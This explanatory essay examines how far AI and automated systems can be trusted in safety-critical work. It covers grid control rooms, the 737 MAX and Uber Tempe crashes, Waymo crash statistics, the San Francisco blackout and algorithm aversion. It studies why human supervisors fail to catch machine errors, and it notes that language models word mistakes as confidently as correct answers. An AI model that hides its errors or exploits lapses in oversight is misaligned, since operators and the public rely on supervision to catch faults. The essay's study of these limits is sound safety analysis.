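Power companies have so far given AI much less authority than software companies have. They routinely use machine learning to forecast demand and wind and solar output, and operators use the forecasts to decide which plants to run. A bad forecast can leave a grid short of power, but operators often have time to correct it. The devices that disconnect lines and plants within fractions of a second mostly follow fixed rules and settings, not trained models.

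Language models are entering control rooms as assistants. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator was about to test Genie, a program that uses generative AI to analyse reports of equipment outages, which engineers had been searching by hand. It was to start by assisting staff, though it could eventually make some decisions itself. Such an assistant can still do harm by omitting an important report, but its summaries affect the grid only through an operator's decisions.

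Researchers have tested more independent systems in simulations. The French grid operator RTE has organised a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs keep a simulated grid working as demand changes and lines fail. The programs can redirect power by changing how lines connect at substations. Many of the best entries learned by trial and error in the simulator, and were not language models. One edition also rewarded programs that warned a human operator before failing, which is close to what Rabanser and colleagues mean by predictable failure. The simulator can produce thousands of emergencies, far more than any operator will see in a career. But a program trained there may depend on details that the real grid doesn't share, such as power plants whose protection settings are all correct.

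Tests of language models in this field have mostly been more like exams. In 2025, EPRI, the power industry's research institute, tested several models on questions written by engineers. The models did well on multiple-choice questions, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to answer in their own words. Control-room work is more like the second kind of question, because nobody gives the operator a list that includes the right action. Such tests also don't measure whether a model can detect errors in its data, which was the main difficulty in Ohio in 2003.

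In 2026 EPRI started SAFERai.power, an initiative to help utilities assess AI before they use it in critical operations. T&D World, a trade magazine, describes three planned products. The first is a framework listing ways AI can fail, levels of autonomy and tiers of use, so that an assistant that summarises reports does not have to meet the same requirements as one that operates switches. The second is a set of templates for both suppliers and utilities to document a system's risks. The third is a free toolkit for doing the assessments.

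More than 25 organisations joined as founding members, including NERC, which writes the North American reliability standards, and MISO and PJM, two of the regional coordinators from the 2003 blackout. Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, which both profit when utilities buy AI, are also members. They have useful technical knowledge, but also a reason to prefer requirements that their products can meet. Asking utilities as well as suppliers for evidence is sensible, because a model that is safe in a control room with good data may be dangerous in one without it.

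Assessing one utility at a time could still miss the danger in the example of the 100 control rooms. If most utilities buy the same few models, each could pass its own assessment while all of them remain exposed to the same mistake.

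## Whether people can catch a machine's mistakes

When an AI assistant in a control room is wrong, the operator has to notice the error and know what to do instead. Pilots, plant operators and test drivers have supervised automatic systems for decades. Most of those systems followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but the supervisor's job was much the same.

### What automation leaves for people

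The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider operators unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough, so the operators get whatever is left, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. An operator who has only watched the machine for several years may have become a novice again. They also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than the job used to require, and they don't know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15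 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, which isn't possible in an emergency.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice if the alarms stop working, which FirstEnergy's operators failed to do in 2003. Making operators log the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

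Checking a computer's decisions is even harder. A computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If a company bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose judgment should count when the person and the computer disagree.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it doesn't test its claims. The operators of the first automated plants had learned to run them by hand, and she reported concern that later generations would lack those skills. If the same happens with AI, human supervision will look more dependable in a company's first years with it than it will be once the employees who learned to do the work without AI have retired.

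### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead someone to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it. Researchers can measure it by giving two groups the same cases, showing a machine's advice to only one group, and making some of that advice wrong on purpose.

Suppose people working alone get 20 of 100 cases wrong. A machine then advises them, correctly in 90 cases and wrongly in 10. With its advice, they get 5 of the 90 wrong. They also get 5 of the other 10 wrong, compared with about 2 if they had worked alone. The machine has halved their errors overall but more than doubled them in the cases where it was mistaken. Overall accuracy would show that the advice helps, but not how poorly people catch the machine's errors.

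### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor had, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to bring the nose down when the angle between the wings and the airflow became too high. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS relied on only one of them at a time.

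On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the plane took off from Jakarta and the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots used switches on their control wheels to bring it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. Later in the flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots didn't fully counter the last few commands, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

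An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar sensor error, killing 157 people. By then the American regulator had told pilots that if this happened, they should disconnect the motor that adjusts the tail and keep it disconnected. The flight data suggest that the crew disconnected it, but the tail was still pushing the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. They apparently reconnected the motor about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

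Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false command and counter it immediately. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate the bad sensor reading that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the bad reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

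On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same bad reading and the same commands. After several commands, the captain disconnected the motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned, so he disconnected it again and flew on to the destination, adjusting the tail by hand. So pilots could catch the fault, though the NTSB noted that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The next crew gained little from this success. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the aircraft's log mentioned neither the continuous shaking nor the checklist the captain had used.

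### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
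| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software changed its classification repeatedly, and each time discarded the record of her movement |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency, but held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The software sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel |

Uber had included the one-second delay because it feared false alarms and expected the operator to act. But the software didn't alert her when the delay began. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Later tests suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or reduced the car's speed.

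The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the impact, and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and could probably have avoided the woman or hit her at a lower speed. About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. The company had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

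The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that the operator would inevitably lose vigilance after 72 routine runs of the route. How much blame she deserves is a separate question from whether Uber should have relied on her. She chose to watch a show, so her case is weak evidence about how conscientious supervisors perform. But research cited by the NTSB supports Green's general point, since it found that people are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails.

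People can therefore become worse at catching a machine's errors as the machine improves. If an AI system errs once in 100 decisions and its supervisor misses a fifth of the errors, one decision in 500 goes wrong. If a newer version errs once in 1,000 decisions and the supervisor, now bored, misses four-fifths of the errors, one decision in 1,250 goes wrong. The machine's error rate has fallen by a factor of ten, but the rate of uncaught errors has fallen by a factor of only 2.5.

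### Qantas flight 72

The pilots of the Qantas Airbus that pitched down over the Indian Ocean in 2008 had no more advance warning than the crews of the 737 MAX. Two seconds after one of the plane's data units began sending false readings at 37,000 feet, the autopilot disconnected and the captain took manual control, according to the official report, as excerpted on Code7700, a website for pilots. The crew then received many cockpit warnings, most of them false.

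Two minutes later the flight computers pushed the nose down, throwing almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. The aircraft lost 650 feet before the crew brought it back to 37,000 feet. Less than three minutes later it dropped again, by about 400 feet. The crew couldn't rule out a third drop, so they headed for Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, and landed about 47 minutes after the second drop. Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, judged their response timely and appropriate (*In-flight upset*, 2011). The aviation news outlet AIN (2017) describes the captain as drawing on his military training.

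The crew caught the mistake only after it had injured people, and nobody could have reacted sooner, since the first false command lasted less than two seconds. Still, the flight shows that a crew can handle a fault for which they have no procedure, in software that had never behaved this way in 28 million flight hours. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the software's weakness could have caused anything worse than it did, so we can't conclude that the pilots prevented a crash. They also had plenty of height and the false commands soon stopped, whereas MCAS kept repeating its commands on planes that had just taken off. According to the ATSB, Airbus later gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty data unit.

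### Experiments on people working with AI

Accidents show what can go wrong, but not how often supervision succeeds. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95 percent of the arrangements, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision.

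To compare different tasks, the researchers divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation of the scores. On this scale, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

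One of the experiments used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine. People who are bad at the task sometimes overrule good advice or accept bad advice. This is a problem for anyone who wants a human supervisor as a safeguard, because companies will mostly buy AI for tasks it does better than their staff.

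These experiments measured average performance, and a supervisor could lower the average and still be worth having. If she introduces ten harmless errors a year but prevents one blackout in ten years, a grid company should keep her. So supporters of the human benchmark can't use these results alone to justify removing the supervisor once an AI system is better. The results also varied widely between experiments, and the tasks may not resemble real work. About 85 percent of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options.

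The experiments also predate most companies' use of AI agents. An agent's supervisor has to follow a long series of actions, or approve them one by one, rather than judge a single answer. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 2,000 is dangerous, its supervisor will see a dangerous one every ten working days on average. Bainbridge's argument and the research on rare failures suggest that supervisors would pay poor attention in these conditions. The software blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her argument to agents in much this way, but it is commentary, and measuring how many dangerous requests people approve would require experiments with real agents.

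### Losing practice

A Polish study tested whether doctors who get used to AI become worse without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied 1,443 patients at four centres who had a colonoscopy without AI in the three months before or after the centres introduced it.

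The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations before AI arrived and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The margin of error on this six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 percent lower. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the research, told Fortune (Rogelberg, 2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

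The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors to AI at random, so something else may have changed. For example, if the centres used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer of them. According to Scimex, the researchers acknowledged the limits of an observational study and called for more research. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but paid less attention when nothing on the screen prompted them, which would be easier to reverse.

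Even if AI caused the whole drop, hospitals would not necessarily be better off without it. Scimex notes that doctors have detected more adenomas with AI in many trials. The drop matters when the AI is unavailable or misses something. A grid operator would face the same difficulty if an assistant failed during a storm.

### What makes supervision work better

Accident investigators usually recommend remedies without testing them against each other, so the evidence on what helps is weaker than the evidence that supervision fails. But supervisors clearly need time. In Tempe, an attentive driver would have had a few seconds to react, while the alert gave the driver only a fifth of a second. Designers can give supervisors more time by making the machine alert them sooner or stop safely while somebody works out what is wrong. In November 2026 the FAA stopped departures while controllers landed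 the aircraft already in the air. A company using an AI agent can require approval for deletions and keep deleted data for a few days.

Supervisors also need information that doesn't come from the machine they are checking. When the instruments on the Lion Air flight disagreed, the first officer asked an air traffic controller what altitude and speed the radar showed. Bainbridge mentions a proposal to wire the most important displays directly to the instruments and have the computer show the details. An operator who reads only an AI assistant's summary of outage reports can't tell whether it has left one out. But if she has to read every report, the assistant saves her no time. A practical compromise is to check a random sample of reports and any that concern critical equipment.

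Operators could keep up their skills by controlling the process manually for a short time in each shift or practising on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general problem-solving rather than set responses to particular faults. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience. Managers who bought the system partly to save on staff may find this hard to accept.

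More alarms can make a machine's faults harder to identify. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB asked for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most when many alerts sound together. It cited Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. A series of failure messages had not helped the crew recognise that the airspeed probes were blocked. Bainbridge wanted machines to fail obviously, because an automatic system can compensate for a growing fault and hide it until nobody can control it. Schneier and Sanders observed that language models often hide their errors by wording them as confidently as correct answers.

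Some popular remedies have little support. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. They see more promise in giving the AI only the parts of a task it does better than people. Only three of the experiments had tested this with the work divided in advance, and the average gain was too uncertain to rely on.

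After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two people per car. It installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and notified a supervisor. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a required break after two, according to the NTSB. Two hours is still four times the limit Bainbridge gave for watching a quiet display, though a road usually offers more to look at. Uber changed the software too. In a simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which is more time than any change to the driver's job could have given her.

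### Failures too fast for people

Bainbridge divided failures by how much time they leave for a response. If a process can run for several minutes without harm, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. With less time, operators may still manage by using responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they are automatic. For failures that take only a few seconds, she thought a reliable automated response was necessary, however expensive. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

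The Iberian grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, so no operator could have supervised each disconnection. Putting a person in charge of an AI system that controlled voltage at that speed would not add a safeguard during the collapse. People would have to act beforehand, when they would have days or months to decide what the system may do, test its response to bad data, and check its settings and correct any that were wrong.

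## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo's driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel to catch a mistake, so the company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has to show in some other way that they are safe. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. This record probably allows the largest comparison so far between a machine and people on a task where errors can kill. Driving safety is also fairly easy to measure because crashes are frequent and the police have recorded them for decades, whereas grid companies have no comparable record of blackouts.

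### How the comparison works

Driverless cars and human drivers are usually compared by crashes per million miles, which is a fair comparison only if both rates cover similar driving. Waymo takes the human rate from police records for the areas where its cars operate. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs.

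Crash reporting also differs. Driverless-car companies have had to report even trivial contacts to the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, while people often settle a minor crash without calling the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported. That means 68 recorded crashes represent 100 real ones, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68. It doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

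Waymo's own staff produce the results using a method they have published in peer-reviewed journals, and the company releases the data so that others can check the results. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges show how much chance could have affected Waymo's count, assuming the human rate is exact.

| Crashes in 271 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% range) |
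|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79 to 85%) |

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles had already found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. The advantage has therefore lasted as the fleet has grown.

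Waymo's cars do best at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404. They injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Usually another vehicle has hit the Waymo car from behind, which its software can do little to prevent.

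### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised test cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 percent.

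In about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent range of 60 to 75 percent. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often. The result for cyclists was unclear, because Waymo had only three crashes with them and the range extended from 62 percent fewer than human drivers to more than three times as many.

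The two studies also show how much the comparison depends on the crash rate used for human drivers. For Phoenix, Teoh and colleagues counted 1.33 injury crashes per million human miles. Correcting that figure by dividing it by 0.68 gives 1.96, almost exactly Waymo's 1.95, and the figures for Los Angeles agree nearly as well. For San Francisco, however, the institute's uncorrected figure is 1.27 and Waymo's is 6.71. The institute counted the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo adjusted for the dense districts where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's approach is more relevant to its service, but its claim of 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on that adjustment. Its own rate there, 0.67, is still about half the institute's uncorrected figure for human drivers.

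According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics say the comparison mainly shows that new cars with automatic emergency braking are safer than old ones. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested this using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer equipment explains little of the difference. Waymo took part in the study, but insurance claims are a separate kind of evidence from police reports.

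Some of the difference in injuries is because nearly half the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. But airbags deploy even in an empty car, and Waymo's airbag crashes fell by about as much as its injury crashes.

The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that average as a fair description of how people drive, but add that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". British law sets a stricter standard by comparing driverless cars with careful and competent human drivers.

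The results also apply only to ordinary streets, and Waymo's excellent record there did not rule out a serious weakness on freeways. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities because of problems around construction sites. On 17 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it off the state's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

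### What the record shows about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so comparing death rates takes far more driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and assumed a fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

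| What the company wants to show | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than the human one, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The death rate is 20 percent lower than the human one | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first row applies the 3/T rule to miles instead of hours. Waymo has now driven nearly the distance in that row, but not without a death. An Arizona news article, *Data*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. The driver of that car fled. Federal records include the death even though the motorcyclist hit the Waymo car.

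Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. In the institute's study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have been in about one fatal crash over Waymo's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none. So Waymo's record of no deaths in that study is only weak evidence.

The comparison may take fewer than 11 billion miles, because a large improvement is easier to detect than a small one. If driverless cars cut deaths by 80 percent, roughly as much as Waymo has cut injuries, about 600 million miles would probably be enough to show that they do better than human drivers. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach that total around the start of 2028. But deaths may not fall as much as injuries, since many fatal crashes happen at speeds that Waymo's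 cars have rarely driven.

### The 94 percent claim

In a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, American investigators recorded one "critical reason" for each crash, the last event in the chain that led to it. In a 2015 summary for NHTSA, Santokh Singh reported that they had assigned this reason to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, and to the vehicle or the surroundings in about 2 percent each. Singh warned readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. Supporters of driverless cars often use the figure to say that human error causes 94 percent of crashes.

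Suppose a driver comes over a hill too fast and hits cars queuing at a badly placed junction. The survey would record the driver's speed as the critical reason, even if moving the junction would also have prevented the crash. As with the nuclear incidents, the share attributed to human error depends on how far back investigators trace the causes.

About 41 percent of the driver-related reasons were failures to notice something, and 33 percent were poor decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions. Software that replaces the driver doesn't get drunk or fall asleep, but it can misidentify a pedestrian, as Uber's did in Tempe, and its developers can set it to drive too fast. In 2020 Alexandra Mueller and two colleagues at the IIHS used the same survey to estimate that driverless cars would prevent only about a third of crashes if they had perfect perception and never became incapacitated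 but otherwise drove as people do.

Waymo's cars have done much better than that, partly because the company designs them to obey speed limits. But their 82 percent reduction in injury crashes doesn't confirm the 94 percent claim either, because the two figures measure different things. People will also keep hitting driverless cars as long as most other cars have human drivers.

### Admitting imperfect cars early

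In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves used a model to compare allowing driverless cars on the road when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Over 30 years, allowing them earlier saved more lives in every combination of conditions they tried, in some cases hundreds of thousands more.

As a simplified example, suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year, and driverless cars could do half of all driving. Cars that are 10 percent safer would then save 2,000 lives a year, and cars that are 75 percent safer would save 15,000. If the safer cars take ten years to develop either way, allowing the 10 percent safer cars on the road now saves 20,000 extra lives. If experience on the road also brings the safer cars two years sooner, the early start saves another 26,000.

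But if an early disaster frightens the public or regulators and delays the better cars by two years, 26,000 more people die, which exceeds the 20,000 lives saved by starting early. The case for early admission therefore depends on how quickly the cars improve and how people react to their failures. It also assumes that a regulator can recognise a car that is 10 percent safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing a 10 percent lower death rate would take roughly four times as many miles as showing a 20 percent lower one.

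So far, serious crashes have mostly set back the companies responsible rather than the whole industry. Uber gave up its self-driving programme after the Tempe crash. General Motors' Cruise lost its permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and later shut down. NHTSA said Cruise had also failed to report the crash fully. Meanwhile, Waymo's driverless miles rose from 9 million in 2023 to 40 million in 2024. This is some evidence against a general backlash, but neither crash involved the largest operator or more than one driverless car.

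### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. An engineering firm hired by PG&E found that the substation's open ventilation and the weather had let moisture condense on an insulating board, according to KTVU's *PG&E*. The moisture, dirt and contact with part of a circuit breaker gave electricity a path across the board, which led to an electric arc and the fire. The building had been open like this since the 1940s.

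Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But a car sometimes also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and it may wait for their answer. The staff don't steer the car.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that requests for confirmation had come in faster than staff could answer them. If staff could answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrived, 120 cars would be waiting after an hour, and the newest would wait 12 minutes for an answer. According to the Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager testified that the cars had coped fairly well at first and that the trouble grew towards evening.

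The confirmation request was a safeguard from the service's early days, and it had worked in smaller outages. In a large outage it became a common cause of failure, because hundreds of cars depended on the same staff. Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that operational management had failed and that the cars' software did not appear to have. The incident also fits Leveson's description of accidents in which every part works as its designers intended.

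The stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive that one of the cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

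Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to remove about 60 of them by hand. These figures come from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. Local News Matters reported more than 1,500 disabled vehicles, but it was probably counting stops, since Waymo had only about 2,500 cars in all its cities. Waymo told state regulators that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

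Waymo's main fix is to tell the whole fleet when there is a regional outage. A manager told a city hearing that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026)). This should shorten the queue for remote assistance, but it removes a human check that Waymo once thought worthwhile. It does less for emergencies in which cars need help for other reasons. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, after which Lurie asked for statewide standards, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

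A more general remedy would be to change what a car does while it waits for remote help. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the car should either keep moving safely or reach a safe condition, which rules out stopping in a traffic lane. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026)).

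An evening like this barely changes crash rates per mile, because a stopped car adds no miles and its stop enters Waymo's figures only if there is a collision. Those figures also exclude a patient who dies because an ambulance was late. Averages hide timing too, as in the example of the identical AI models in 100 control rooms. The 1,600 stops on 20 December all happened within hours, when San Francisco most needed clear roads. Spread evenly over a year, they would have amounted to four or five a day, and few people would have noticed.

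Waymo's cars could prevent hundreds of injuries a year and still make a disaster worse, so a city needs separate evidence of how they perform in emergencies. Koopman told Reuters that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Waymo could provide some of that proof by running a drill on a quiet night, withholding remote help from part of its fleet and counting how many cars stop in traffic.

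## Whether people judge machines more harshly than humans

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, yet safety specialists still want more proof from the company, which its supporters might call a double standard. Judging a machine more harshly than a human can mean ignoring its advice, blaming it more for the same harm, or requiring it to be safer before anyone may use it. Researchers have mostly studied these separately, and people who are harsh on machines in one way are often lenient in another.

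### Whose advice people follow

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer a person's judgment to a formula's even when the formula is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated its cause in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first experiment, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the main task, some participants saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to base a bonus of up to $10 on their own predictions or the model's.

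Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than they did. This cost them money on average, because the model outperformed people in all five experiments. In one experiment, participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's instead of their own, and seeing the model's mistakes still made them less likely to choose it. Pride in their own predictions therefore can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

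Suppose an AI assistant is wrong in 10 percent of cases and a control-room operator is wrong in 20 percent. If the operator stops using the assistant after its first visible mistake, she has about a 65 percent chance of stopping within ten cases, even though the assistant is wrong half as often as she is.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Participants who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45 percent of the way towards it on average, while those who thought it came from other people moved 30 percent. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore go up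 to 152 on an algorithm's advice but only to 149 on other people's. The preference also appeared when participants forecast the popularity of songs and whether two people would find each other attractive. Other researchers who were given a description of one of these experiments predicted the opposite result.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model's results chose it more often than they chose a person. Participants who saw the model err turned against it, but nobody in the weight experiment saw the algorithm err. The results also depend on what people compare the machine with. Most people rely too little on anyone's advice because they overrate their own judgment, so someone who prefers her own guess to a machine's may have nothing against machines. When Logg and colleagues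 made participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened.

People's preferences also depend on what they know about accuracy. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed data from a paper that had claimed people always prefer a human medical provider to an AI one. They found that participants preferred the human only when the two had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it did better. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies by Xin Qin and colleagues, found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a person and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise they preferred the person.

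These are averages, and people differ. In the research behind *In Praise of Computation*, participants split about evenly when they were simply asked to choose between a person and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many did not.

The most relevant finding for a grid company may come from one of Logg's experiments, in which 70 national-security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than ordinary people did and made less accurate estimates as a result. Control-room operators are also experienced professionals and might do the same. This is consistent with the research on automation bias, since operators can ignore a tool they have seen fail and still trust another too much because it has never visibly failed.

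One remedy is to give people some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. An operator who can adjust a forecast may be less likely to abandon it, but she may also make a good forecast worse.

### Whom people blame

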